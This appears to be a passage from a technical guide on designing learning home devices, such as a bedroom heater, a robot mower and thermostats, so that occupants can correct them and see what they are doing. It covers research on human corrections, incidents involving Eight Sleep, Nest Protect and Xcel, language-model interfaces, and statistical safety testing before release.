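Their method represents the objective as a weighted sum of features of the robot's path. After a push, the robot compares the path the person seems to want with the one it had planned. It then increases the penalty on features the person reduced, decreases the penalty on those they increased, and replans the rest of the movement.

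Suppose a robot mower charges itself 1 for each metre it travels and nothing for passing close to flowers. It plans a 10-metre route with 4 metres beside the roses, and the owner pushes it onto an 11-metre route that avoids them. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two costs change as follows:

- Cost per metre travelled: 1 + 0.1 × (10 − 11) = 0.9
- Cost per metre beside the roses: 0 + 0.1 × (4 − 0) = 0.4

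The original route now totals 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 10.6 and the owner's route totals 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. The mower takes the route with the lower total, so one push is enough to change its choice.

The push also lowered the mower's penalty for distance, although the owner probably did not want longer routes. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), by the same researchers, addresses this with a method that changes only one weight after each correction. In the example, the mower would raise its penalty for the roses, leave its penalty for distance at 1, and still choose the owner's route.

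A push is harder to interpret if the reason for it is not among the robot's features. An owner might push the mower away from the roses because a hedgehog is asleep there. A mower with no feature for hedgehogs would infer that the owner cares about the roses. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes an approach by Bobu and colleagues in which the robot learns less from a correction that its current model explains badly.

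### The timing of corrections

The timing of an intervention may also be informative, because the person had let the robot carry on until then. Wang and colleagues tested this with recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm. Each person watched for an hour while the arm tried to put shapes into matching holes, and could grab the gripper at any point. The arm followed fixed plans that included deliberate mistakes, such as heading for the wrong hole. Participants believed that it was learning from them and that its success would earn them a bonus, but everyone received the full bonus.

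The researchers first trained software to predict whether and when a person would step in. It used seven features of the movement, including its direction, its consistency and how clearly it revealed the robot's goal. It predicted interventions better than a version that used only the path's efficiency, the feature the usual noisy-choice model would suggest. No single feature dominated the predictions, and leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of them.

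The researchers then tried to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. With only the start of the correction to go on (where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first moved it), including timing improved the estimate for corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned movement. A robot could therefore begin to help before the person had finished pushing.

Timing did not help in two other cases. When the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, the combined estimate became worse than one based on position and direction alone. Many people waited until the arm was almost at the board, and by then the place where they grabbed it was nearly enough to identify the goal. Timing also added nothing once the correction was complete, because people usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole.

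In an earlier analysis by the same group, people tended to intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. An early correction may therefore reflect what the person expected of the robot as well as how bad the movement was.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from the same recordings to learn how people valued each moment of a movement. The method turns each correction into comparisons between pairs of moments. It assumes that the person's movement after stepping in is better than what the robot would have done. It also assumes either that the movement before the correction got steadily worse until the person stepped in, or that it improved to a peak and then got worse.

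The comparisons after the intervention were particularly good for inferring the goal, but only when the method compared the two paths at 30 matching points instead of as wholes. Assuming a steady decline worked best for predicting how soon a person would intervene, with an average error of about a second. Combining the two gave strong results on both tasks, but was not significantly better than the best single method on either. The results also held for people whose corrections had not been used to train the software. Wang did not use the learned values to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether they would reduce how many corrections people have to make.

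These assumptions may not suit a heater. Suppose the bedroom warms from 17 to 21 °C and the occupant then turns the dial down. Assuming a steady decline would imply that she liked the room less and less as it warmed, although she may have been cold at 17 and comfortable at 19. The version with a peak makes more sense here, even though it did worse with the robot arm. The participants were also watching the arm closely and could grab it at once, but an occupant may turn the dial down at three in the morning because she has just woken up, even if the room has been too hot since midnight.

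### The bed that needed the cloud

A correction can help only if it reaches the device. Eight Sleep's Pod is a mattress cover that heats and cools, and some owners also have a motorised base that raises the head or legs. At about 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed, and owners lost control of their beds. 404 Media reported that some beds were stuck with the heat on full and others in a sitting position. Unplugging the bed did not always solve the problem. It does not lower a raised base, and one owner quoted by Gizmodo found that the bed kept turning itself on and off when they tried to restart it after unplugging it.

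Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised the same day. "That is not the experience we want to provide," he wrote, in a post quoted by AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*.

Eight Sleep then added an offline control called Backup Mode, described in *Making the Pod outage-proof*. The phone app connects directly to the bed over Bluetooth, so the owner can turn the Pod on or off, change the temperature, silence sounds, dismiss an alarm and flatten the base. Autopilot, the learned temperature control, stops in this mode because it relies on remote computers to detect sleep stages.

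Backup Mode fixes the worst of the problem, since a person lying in an overheated bed can now turn the bed off without the cloud. It starts automatically after five minutes if the home Wi-Fi fails, but in a cloud outage Eight Sleep's incident team has to enable it for the affected beds, so the sleeper depends on someone at the company noticing the outage at night. Backup Mode also works only through the app, which a guest or a partner may not have.

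The bedtime schedule does not run in Backup Mode either, so a bed that is off when the outage begins stays off until someone turns it on. Following a list of times and temperatures takes very little computing, so a simple controller inside the bed, like the safety controller in the Simplex architecture, could follow the previous night's schedule until the connection returned.

### The alarm that mistook movement for a command

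Nest's Protect smoke alarm had an override, Nest Wave, that was too easy to trigger. It let people silence some alerts by waving an arm near the alarm. Green Building Advisor describes its convenience for someone who has burnt the toast and would otherwise stand on a chair to pull out the battery. That convenience has some safety value, because an alarm with no battery cannot detect the next fire.

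In laboratory tests, Nest found that other movement nearby could have the same effect as a wave. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) says that activity near the product can stop the alarm from sounding immediately during a fire. People move around a lot in a fire, so they could trigger the feature by accident. The recall covered about 440,000 alarms, all shipped with the feature switched on.

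Nest stopped selling the alarm in April 2014, before anyone had reported harm. Its chief executive, Tony Fadell, told owners that disabling the feature at once was "the best and safest thing to do", according to ACHR News' *Nest Issues Consumer Safety Notice* (2014). In the letter quoted by The Christian Science Monitor's *Citing safety fears, Nest will halt sales of its Protect smoke alarm*, he attributed the problem to "a unique combination of circumstances". CPSC had recorded no incidents, injuries or property damage by the formal recall in May. A software update turned the feature off, but owners who had never connected their alarm to the internet had to do so to receive it. The alarm returned to shops about two months after sales stopped.

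The feature could have seemed to work very well in ordinary use. Suppose one alarm in 200 is a real fire, people wave at half of the false alarms, and other movement is mistaken for a wave in a tenth of real fires. About 999 in every 1,000 detected waves would then silence a false alarm, but the alarm would still be late in one fire out of ten. Designers therefore have to measure how often an override triggers by accident in the rare situations where that is dangerous, as well as how often it does what people want.

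The bedroom heater's off switch should be easy to use because stopping the heater removes a source of danger. Silencing a smoke alarm removes a protection, so it should require a deliberate action, such as holding a button for two seconds. The silence should end automatically after a few minutes, or sooner if the smoke gets thicker.

### The thermostats that a utility locked

On a hot Tuesday in August 2022, Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of Colorado customers in a programme called AC Rewards, removing an override that had worked until then. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that the lock affected 22,000 customers and lasted for hours. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reported that 22,190 of Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers were enrolled in the programme. The two figures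 match if the lock covered everyone enrolled, but they don't measure how many people tried to change the temperature and failed.

Tony Talarico was one of those who tried, at his partner's house in Arvada. The thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and he told Denver7 that he had not known it could be locked. On social media, other customers reported indoor temperatures of up to 88 °F (31 °C).

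Xcel's vice president Emmett Romine replied that the programme was voluntary and that customers had joined for its incentives, a $100 credit and $25 a year. He blamed the emergency on an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. It was the first time in six years that customers could not override an adjustment.

The written terms partly support the company. According to 9NEWS, Xcel's website said that customers could opt out of adjustments at any time, except for rare ones triggered by a system emergency. Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for Minnesota allow a mandatory adjustment only after a formal alert that the electricity supply cannot meet expected demand, and commit the company to notifying customers by email. They also let the company change the conditions for customers who opt out often, or remove those customers from the programme. The terms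 for Colorado may have differed.

Customers may never have read the exception, and Xcel had reason to suspect this. *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), from Xcel's subsidiary Public Service Company of Colorado, includes a consultant's evaluation of the summer of 2020. Most newly enrolled customers who answered a survey expected advance notice of adjustments by email or through their thermostat's app. The company sent no emails, and few people remembered a notice in the app. They generally learned of an adjustment while it was happening, from the thermostat or because the house was getting warmer. In April 2022, four months before the lockout, the company promised better communication.

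Some people said they had never joined. One of them, Thomas Nunley, said in Denver7's follow-up that Xcel had locked his thermostat and that he had never received a reward. Lisa Bledsoe paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner had broken, but the technician found nothing wrong. She was not in AC Rewards, but a decade earlier she had joined an older Xcel programme that switches air conditioners off and on. When asked whether the company would give more notice, Romine called it "a terrific point".

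Even when the account holder gives informed consent, a partner, a lodger or a visiting grandparent can lose the use of the thermostat without agreeing to it or receiving the $25.

Some other programmes let people override adjustments. Seattle City Light promises in its *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* that it will never override a decision to opt out. Under Google's terms for a similar programme in British Columbia, people can override an adjustment by turning the thermostat, but they may lose their reward.

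A utility would need more participants to get the same relief this way. In surveys after the 2020 adjustments, 20% of the Colorado participants said they had opted out. If the same share had opted out in the emergency, and every home saved the same amount of power, Xcel would have needed about 27,700 households instead of 22,190. Among people who knew that an adjustment was happening, 44% said they had opted out, which would raise the number to about 39,600. That estimate is probably too high, since people who were uncomfortable were more likely to notice the adjustment. Still, a utility that informs its customers properly should expect more of them to opt out.

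If a utility locks thermostats, it can at least set a temperature at which the lock releases. The consultant had suggested in 2021 that Xcel consider such a threshold if the programme did not already have one. A release at 82 °F (28 °C), for example, would have given people back control of their thermostats before their homes reached 88 °F.

In August 2026, Xcel Energy told customers on the programme's sign-up page that they could "opt out of any event, any time". That is untrue if the company still reserves the right to lock thermostats in an emergency.

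## Showing people what the device is doing and why

Lisa Bledsoe, the Colorado customer who paid $99 for a repair visit, noticed that her house was hot but blamed her air conditioner. An occupant can correct a device only after noticing that something has changed and working out what caused it.

Both steps are hard with a thermostat. Yang and Newman describe the output of learning systems like the Nest as "mostly invisible", because people usually notice a change afterwards, if at all. One participant pressed his Nest to show he was still at home whenever it wrongly went into Auto-Away. When Auto-Away later stopped turning on, he suspected he had pressed the thermostat too often. Months later he decided the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement. A display of when it last detected someone could have shown him this much sooner.

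### Four things to show

| What to show | Bedroom heater | What an occupant may do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Element on, room at 17 °C, target 20 °C | Turn up a heater that is already at full power |
| Next action | Down to 18 °C at 23:00 | Change a setting that was about to change anyway |
| Reason | Target lowered: no movement since 19:00 | Blame the schedule or another person |
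| What it has learned | 23 °C on weekday nights, from changes on Monday and Tuesday | Correct the same mistake every night |

The current state that a device shows should come from a measurement. If the heater's relay sticks closed, a light that follows the controller's "off" command goes dark while the element is still hot. The light should depend on the current through the element. Some webcams have a similar weakness. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues explain that the recording light usually shares a connection with the camera, but that software controls it on some models. Other researchers had recorded video on older Mac laptops with the light off.

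### Lights, sounds, dials and schedules

A small light is cheap and silent, but it can show very little. Harrison, Horstman and colleagues observe in *Unlocking the expressivity of point lights* (2012) that most products use only on, off and blinking. A blinking light on a toaster could mean that the toast is done, still cooking or jammed, so people have to memorise what it means on each device.

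Adding colours can make a device more confusing. *Capturing the Connections* (2017) describes a recording of someone using a smart plug, which one might expect to be either on or off. When the button in the phone app turned orange, the user glanced up at the plug and hovered a finger over the button, unsure what to do.

People also miss lights. Portnoff and colleagues had 98 people work at laptops whose cameras switched on for ten seconds at a time, along with a blue light. When the researchers later gave them a list of possible events, 45% said they had noticed the light during a computer task, but only 5% had noticed it while filling in a paper questionnaire in front of the same laptop. Of the 44 people who noticed it during the computer task, 20 reported the light but not the recording, so they may not have known what it meant. Many more people noticed symbols that filled the screen in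 a second experiment, with 93% noticing them during computer tasks and 59% during other tasks.

A heater's light stays on for longer than ten seconds, which should help, but the occupant is usually looking at something else or asleep.

| Means | Strength | Typical misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Silent, and visible across a room | "On" could mean heating, plugged in or faulty |
| Sound | Reaches someone who is looking elsewhere | The listener blames another device |
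| Dial with a motor | Shows the target in the place where people change it | The occupant takes the target for the room's temperature |
| Visible schedule | Shows the next action and what the heater has learned | The occupant thinks somebody chose a temperature that the heater learned by accident |
| Movement | Shows where a mower is going before it gets there | The observer takes a detour for a fault |

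Sound is best kept for rare events that need someone to act, such as the fire cut-off tripping on a freezing night. A beep for every setpoint change would wake people, and they would soon ignore it.

On a heater with a schedule, an ordinary dial can show the wrong target temperature. If the schedule lowers the target from 20 °C to 16 °C, the dial still points to 20 °C. A motor can turn the dial to 16 °C so that everyone in the room, including guests, can see the correct target, although they may think another person turned it.

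A schedule can show people the most about what a device is doing, but many devices have nowhere to display one. *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) notes that most smart home devices have no screen, and its interviewees mainly used phone apps. If a schedule appears only in the buyer's app, no one else in the house can see it.

### Movement that reveals a goal

*Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights* (Baraka and Veloso, 2018) proposes lights for mobile robots because speech and on-screen text may fail while a robot is moving. A robot mower's route can also show people what it will do next.

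*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. The two can conflict because the most direct route is often the expected one, but the start of that route may look the same for several goals.

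Their model assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. After watching part of a route, the observer gives each possible goal the probability

P(goal | route so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−(cost so far + lowest cost from here to the goal)) / exp(−lowest cost from the start to the goal)

The more roundabout the observed route would be as a way to reach a goal, the less probable that goal becomes. The legibility score is the average probability of the robot's true goal over the whole movement, with the early part weighted more heavily.

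Suppose a mower is about 6 metres from both its charging dock and a child's sandpit, which is 2 metres to the left of the dock. Each metre of travel carries a penalty of 1, and a parent watching initially thinks both destinations equally likely. If the mower drives straight towards the dock, the parent is only 58% sure at the halfway point that it is going there. If the mower swings 1.5 metres to the right, the parent is 75% sure at that stage, and the route is only 0.7 metres longer.

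Under the formula, a wider swing of 4.5 metres to the right raises the probability further, to 85%. But it adds almost 5 metres to the route, and a real parent would probably think the mower was lost. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap how inefficient the route may be.

They tested the idea with videos of a moving dot, a robot and a person. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which of two objects the movement was aimed at. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, exaggerated movements averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, a statistically significant but small effect. In a second experiment with 297 people and only the dot, exaggeration helped only up to a point. In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of the movement. When the exaggeration was extreme rather than moderate, they were less confident about the goal and more inclined to think the dot was heading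 for neither object.

The model also has to represent what the observer considers efficient. When the researchers asked five people how the robot would reach for an object, each imagined a different path. An owner whose last mower wandered at random would probably learn nothing from a deliberate curve in the new one's path.

### Redesigning the heater

Yang and Newman ended their Nest study with three design proposals, which they did not test.

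*Exception flagging* means the device learns from ordinary use, but people can mark a change that it should not learn from. The bedroom heater could have a "just tonight" button beside the dial. If the occupant with flu pressed it on Monday, that evening's 23 °C would not count towards a new schedule.

The occupant might forget to press the button, or not yet know how long she will be ill. Yang and Newman recognise that people may find exceptions easier to identify afterwards, but leave open when to ask about them. The heater already has to get her agreement before making a repeated change permanent, and that is a good time to ask. Its display could read "23 °C on Monday and Tuesday. Every weekday?" By Wednesday she has recovered and can answer no.

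*Incidental intelligibility* means adding small explanations to things people are already doing, because few people want to study a thermostat. When someone turns the dial, the display could show "22 °C until 23:00, then 18 °C". When the heater starts early, it could show "Warming up for 7:00". On a −5 °C morning, the heater has to start at about 5:15, and without that message, someone woken by the relay might think the clock was wrong or the heater had a dangerous fault.

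*Constrained engagement* means occasionally asking people for a little thought. The limit has to cover all the devices in a home together. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 21 connected devices per US household in 2025. If each device asked one question a week, the household would have to answer three a day. The heater could ask at most once a month and otherwise leave its schedule unchanged. It would learn slowly, but the dial would still work.

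Yang and Newman think the Nest mostly got this balance right, because people enjoyed using it and looked at its records. One participant saw that his air conditioner had been running for ten or more hours a day. After he raised the setting by one degree, the air conditioner ran for six or seven. But once people had settled on a schedule, they looked at it and the records less, so a design that relies on their curiosity will work best in the first few weeks.

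Mozer drew a similar conclusion from living in the adaptive house near Boulder. Yang and Newman report his view that such a house has to "educate" its occupants about how it works, so that they can act sensibly when it partly or completely fails. Mozer and colleagues' lessons include "Hide the interface", but also giving people information to help them decide, such as the consequences of turning up the thermostat.

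The heater can do both by showing the consequences only while someone is turning the dial. Suppose it is six in the morning, the room is at 16 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and someone turns the dial past 20 to 24 °C. The display could show "20 °C at 7:00, 24 °C at 8:30". The 7:00 estimate stays the same as the dial goes higher, so a person who believes in the valve theory can see that a higher setting will not warm the room faster. Instructions for running the heater as a plain thermostat should be on a printed label in case the display has failed.

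### Adding a language model

People could instead talk to the heater through a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. A parent could then ask for 22 °C only for the night a child has a fever, without a special button.

In *Thoughtful Things* (2024), King, Yu and colleagues built a lamp and a thermostat that take typed requests and answer questions about themselves. Their language models are small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so the devices need no cloud service. The designers list every mode, setting and sensor reading the device can have. Software then generates 200 random states, and a larger model, GPT-4, writes example requests, questions and answers for them. The small model trains on these examples and then on GPT-4's corrections of its mistakes.

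The researchers tested each device with 100 commands, half of them requests for explanations. GPT-4 graded the responses, and three people who checked some of the grades largely agreed with them. The models quickly became accurate for settings with few possible values. But accuracy here means that an answer fits the device's current state, and the researchers did not connect the thermostat to any heating.

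The paper gives "why did the heat turn off?" as a question someone might ask a thermostat that follows a learned schedule. But the prototype's description of itself contains only its mode, the room temperature and the setpoint, with no schedule or history. It could report that the setpoint is 16 °C, but it couldn't explain that the heater lowered it because a sleeping baby lay still, or why the bedroom was cold on Thursday.

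*AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) concentrates on instructions. Its assistant also runs locally, on a computer costing about £200 to £300. It sorts commands into direct ones such as "Turn on bedroom light", indirect ones such as "The room is too hot", and ambiguous ones such as "I want to relax". For ambiguous commands, it shows its plan and waits for the user to approve or correct it.

The assistant learns from those answers by giving more weight to recent and similar requests, and a request's weight halves about every seven days. Suppose someone says "I'm going to bed" on ten nights. She wants the heater off for the first eight and on for the last two, when she has flu. On the eleventh night the formula gives a 29% probability that she wants it on, so two unusual nights would not outweigh her habit. But the published version learns only whether a device should be on or off, so it could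 not learn that she prefers 18 °C to 23 °C.

In tests with 12 simulated devices, AdaHome carried out 86.7% of direct commands correctly. At that rate, a household that gave two direct commands a day would see about two mistakes a week, far more than with a dial. Over several exchanges, AdaHome's choices matched users' preferences 88% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a method that adds past interactions to the model's prompt.

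Yu and colleagues tried a related system that collects its proposed actions for one final review, where the user can change them. They tested it with 15 people and found that it reduced mental effort. They also report that one earlier system took up to 151 seconds to process a simple instruction.

### Explanations that don't match the controller

A language model can give a fluent reason that played no part in the controller's decision. Suppose the guard has blocked heating because of a faulty thermometer. A model that sees only the temperature and setpoint might answer that the room is warm enough. The occupant would then have no reason to check the thermometer, so a wrong explanation can be worse than none. King and colleagues' prototype checks that a new setting is valid before applying it, but displays explanations without a similar check.

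The heater can avoid most of this by recording the reason when it acts. It acts for only a few reasons: the schedule, an early start, a lack of movement, a manual change, the price, the guard or a fault. Designers can write one sentence for each, such as "Target lowered: no movement since 19:00", so the heater doesn't need a language model. If they add one, it should only rephrase the recorded reason.

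An optimising controller weighs price, weather and comfort together, so there may be no single reason why it turned a heater off. To check whether one input made the difference, its software can repeat the calculation with that input changed. If the heater would have stayed on at yesterday's price, "Off because of the price" is a fair explanation. If several changes would each have kept it on, the display should not present one of them as the whole reason.

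Accurate explanations can also reveal too much. A heater's message "No movement since Tuesday" helps an occupant who comes home to a cold bedroom, but it would also help a burglar or an intrusive landlord. The heater should show this message on its own display and not in any app that people outside the home can use.

### Who can use a conversation

A guest may not know that the heater takes spoken commands, or may speak another language. A baby cannot ask anything, and a deaf person may not hear the answer. Even in the enthusiast households that Yang and Newman studied, people other than the main user often treated the Nest like their old thermostat, and they would probably ignore a conversational feature too.

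Smart speakers are themselves hard to understand. *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers* (Avdic and Vermeulen, 2019) investigated the trouble people have understanding and controlling them, for instance when the speaker operates other devices. If a speaker can control the heater, an occupant whose heater turned off has to consider the speaker as a possible cause, along with the schedule, the app and the guard.

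Conversation is still worth offering for requests that people can't make with a dial, as long as they can stop the heater and find out what it is doing without talking to it. A spoken request should also show on the controls. If one occupant asks for 22 °C tonight, the dial should turn to 22 and the "just tonight" button should light up, so that a partner who comes in later can see the change and reverse it by hand.

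## Testing behaviour before release

The bedroom heater now has limits, a goal, a learning rule and controls that let people correct it. Before the manufacturer sells it, someone has to check that the finished heater does what its specification requires, and that the specification suits the homes people will put it in. The work has six steps:

1. Turn each limit and goal into a pass criterion, meaning a measurement with a threshold.
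2. Build scenarios, each of which combines a room, some weather, some people and perhaps a fault.
3. Run the heater's software through the scenarios in simulation.
4. Test real heaters in a laboratory, including some with parts that engineers have deliberately broken.
5. Put heaters in trial homes.
6. Decide whether the evidence is good enough to release the product.

Engineers should set the criteria before they see any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to loosen a threshold that the heater has just missed. "The heater keeps people comfortable" is too vague to test. The criteria below are specific enough that the heater could fail them, although the thresholds are only illustrative.

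| Requirement | Pass criterion | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on overheating | With the main relay stuck closed, the second relay cuts the power before the air passes 26 °C, in 100 trials out of 100 | Laboratory |
| A warm room by seven | The room is within 0.5 °C of the setpoint at 7:00 on 19 mornings out of 20, if it is −5 °C or warmer outside | Simulation, then trial homes |
| Learning | Two evenings at 23 °C do not change the schedule unless an occupant agrees | Simulation |
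| Correction | The dial takes effect within two seconds with the Wi-Fi off | Laboratory |
| Protection from cold | While the heater is on, an occupied bedroom falls below 12 °C less than once in a million hours | Trial homes |

An engineer can check the dial in a minute. The criterion for cold bedrooms concerns a very rare event, and testing it takes longer than all the other tests combined.

### Harm from a device that has not broken

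Carmakers ran into this problem with automatic emergency braking. The system can mistake something harmless for an obstacle and brake hard, and the vehicle behind may then hit the braking car, even though no component has failed.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm caused by gaps in the specification, or by sensors or software that perform too poorly for the job. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from broken parts. Both standards are for road vehicles, so a heater manufacturer can borrow ISO 21448's method but cannot use it to certify a heater.

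In the earlier example of the sleeping baby, the heater's specification treats a lack of movement as a lack of people, which is a *functional insufficiency* in the standard's terms. A baby lying still is the *triggering condition* that exposes it, and letting the room go cold is the *hazardous behaviour*.

The standard divides scenarios into four groups, according to whether anyone has thought of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the heater, the groups might look like this:

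| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The occupant goes to bed at eleven and gets up at seven | A baby lies still and the heater lowers the target |
| **Unknown** | A party balloon drifts past the motion sensor, and the heater warms an empty room for half an hour | A robot vacuum keeps resetting the timer that prevents unattended heating |

Nobody can fill in the bottom row in advance, and its two examples no longer belonged there once someone had written them down. The vacuum matters because scheduled heating stops only after 24 hours without movement. If the motion sensor reacts to a vacuum that cleans every day at noon, the heater could run throughout a family's two-week holiday, possibly with a blanket that the vacuum has pushed against it.

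Engineers change the design to deal with known hazardous scenarios, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to look for unknown ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) lists varying the details of scenarios, systematically or at random, among the methods the standard offers. The paper also notes that the size of a group of scenarios reflects how many it contains, not how risky they are. For example, one scenario that happens every night can do more harm than a hundred that each happen once a decade.

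The method has weaknesses that matter for household devices. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard defines "intended" functionality as the specified functionality, although what engineers intended, what they wrote down and what society wants can all differ. The standard's definition of harm covers only people, so damage such as burst pipes would not count.

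The standard also lets engineers drop a hazard from the analysis if people can control it "in general". Putze and colleagues object that some chance of harm can remain. Most people can warm a cold bedroom by turning a dial, so engineers could class the hazard as controllable in general and drop it without considering the baby.

### Choosing scenarios

Even ten properties of a home, such as outdoor temperature, room size and number of occupants, give almost 10 million combinations if each has five possible values. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and the right choice depends on what they want to learn.

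Difficult scenarios are useful for finding faults, but to estimate how often the heater will fail in use, engineers need scenarios drawn at random in the proportions found in real homes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a vehicle that has passed every scenario on a long list has an unknown risk of crashing, because the list doesn't show how often each scenario occurs.

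Finding more faults does not always make a product much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing dozens of faults like these in the heater could improve it less than fixing one that occurs whenever the clocks change. Zhao and colleagues find that neither approach is always better, so a manufacturer should use both and keep the results separate.

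### Simulated occupants

Engineers can test a heater that learns from its occupants by simulating an occupant with a known preferred temperature, a daily routine and a rule for when to turn the dial. They run the heater's software with this occupant for a simulated winter, then compare what the heater learned with the preference they set.

| Simulated household | What happens | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
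| One person with steady habits | Prefers 19 °C and sometimes adjusts the dial | The learned setpoint is within 0.5 °C of 19 °C after three weeks |
| A couple who disagree | They turn the dial to 18 and 22 °C on alternate evenings | The schedule does not follow whoever turned the dial last |
| A guest | Sets 23 °C for a week, after which the hosts turn it back | Any change the heater made to the schedule is gone within two days |
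| Illness | The occupant sets 23 °C for two evenings | The schedule stays the same unless the occupant agrees to a change |
| Absence | Nobody is home for two weeks | Frost heating works, scheduled heating stops after 24 hours, and the learned preference does not move |
| Someone confined to bed | Hardly moves and cannot reach the dial | The room stays above 12 °C |
| The same household twice | In the second run, every date is exactly a week later | Both runs produce the same schedule |

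The last row uses *metamorphic testing*, in which engineers make a change that should not matter and check that the result stays the same. They can do this without knowing the correct schedule. Switching the app to Fahrenheit or renaming a user should also make no difference. Moving the dates by one day is a poor test, because a heater may rightly run differently on Saturday than on Friday.

The timing of unusual evenings can matter more than their number. Under the learning rule described earlier, similar changes on two weekdays in a row alter the schedule for all weekdays. If a simulated occupant wanted 23 °C instead of 18 °C on 5% of weekday evenings, at random, the rule would wrongly change the schedule at least once in 22% of homes over a 26-week winter. If the same number of unusual evenings came as three-weekday illnesses, there would be about two illnesses per winter, and each would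 change the schedule. A simulation that scattered the evenings at random would therefore make the rule look far safer than it is.

The test is also too easy if the simulated occupant turns the dial according to the same formula that the learning software assumes. The software will then do very well, but the test will show little except that the two programs use the same formula. A separate team should write the simulated occupants and include some who don't follow it, such as believers in the valve theory.

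Recordings from real homes help, but the people in them can't react to anything the new heater does differently. Engineers can't learn from a simulation how many real households are like each simulated one, whether someone half asleep understands the question "Tonight, or every night?", or whether people give up on the heater and buy another. Even 10,000 simulated winters, or 44 million hours, would measure only how often a simulated heater fails with simulated people. Zhao and colleagues report that there is still no rigorous way to measure how realistic a driving simulation is and convert that into a statement about risk.

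### Laboratory tests and trial homes

In the laboratory, engineers put a real heater in a room whose temperature they control. They weld the relay closed, cover the grille with a towel, disconnect the thermometer, cut the power during an update and switch off the Wi-Fi. Some of these tests also check assumptions that may be built into the simulation, such as that a relay always opens when the software sends the signal to open it.

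Trials in homes test the heater with real people and rooms. Each home needs a second thermometer that the heater cannot read, because a heater with a faulty thermometer would record a normal night. The researchers also need a diary or a bed sensor to show who was in the bedroom, so that they can tell a cold occupied room from a cold empty one. They should talk to everyone in the home, including people who did not volunteer for the trial.

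The records have to distinguish between types of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can stop a car's planned manoeuvre, and that can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or allowing a dangerous one. They show that records which count failures without giving their type can lead even an assessor who tries to be cautious to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The heater's guard can also fail in two ways, and the type matters because cutting the power unnecessarily leaves the room chilly for a while, whereas failing to cut it when needed may cause an infant to overheat.

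It can be hard to tell whether the guard was right to act. If it cuts the power at 24.9 °C and the room peaks at 25.3 °C, nobody has seen how hot the room would have become with the power on. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a car that brakes and then has no accident. The usual answer is to simulate the event without the intervention, but the result then depends on the simulation.

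### Counting hours without a failure

The number of hours needed for the cold-bedroom criterion follows from a short calculation. Suppose failures are independent and occur at a constant rate *r* per hour. The probability of no failures in *t* hours is then e^(−*rt*). The manufacturer wants a test that a heater with a rate of one in a million hours or worse would pass at most 5% of the time:

e^(−*t*/1,000,000) = 0.05, so *t* = −ln(0.05) × 1,000,000 ≈ 3.0 million hours

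*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448 uses the same formula to calculate how far a car with emergency braking must drive in testing. The heater's test would take 342 years with one heater, but could be completed in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, across ten thousand homes.

If one failure occurs, the manufacturer needs about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim, because that is when the probability of at most one failure, e^(−*rt*)(1 + *rt*), falls to 5%. The table also shows how often a very good heater, with a true rate of one failure in 10 million hours, would pass each test.

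| Failures allowed | Hours needed | Chance that the very good heater passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 97% |

The manufacturer has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it could extend a trial from 3.0 million hours to 4.7 million after one failure, a heater that fails once in a million hours would have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. In their approach, the manufacturer may have to modify the product after a failure, depending on how severe it was, and then start a new test.

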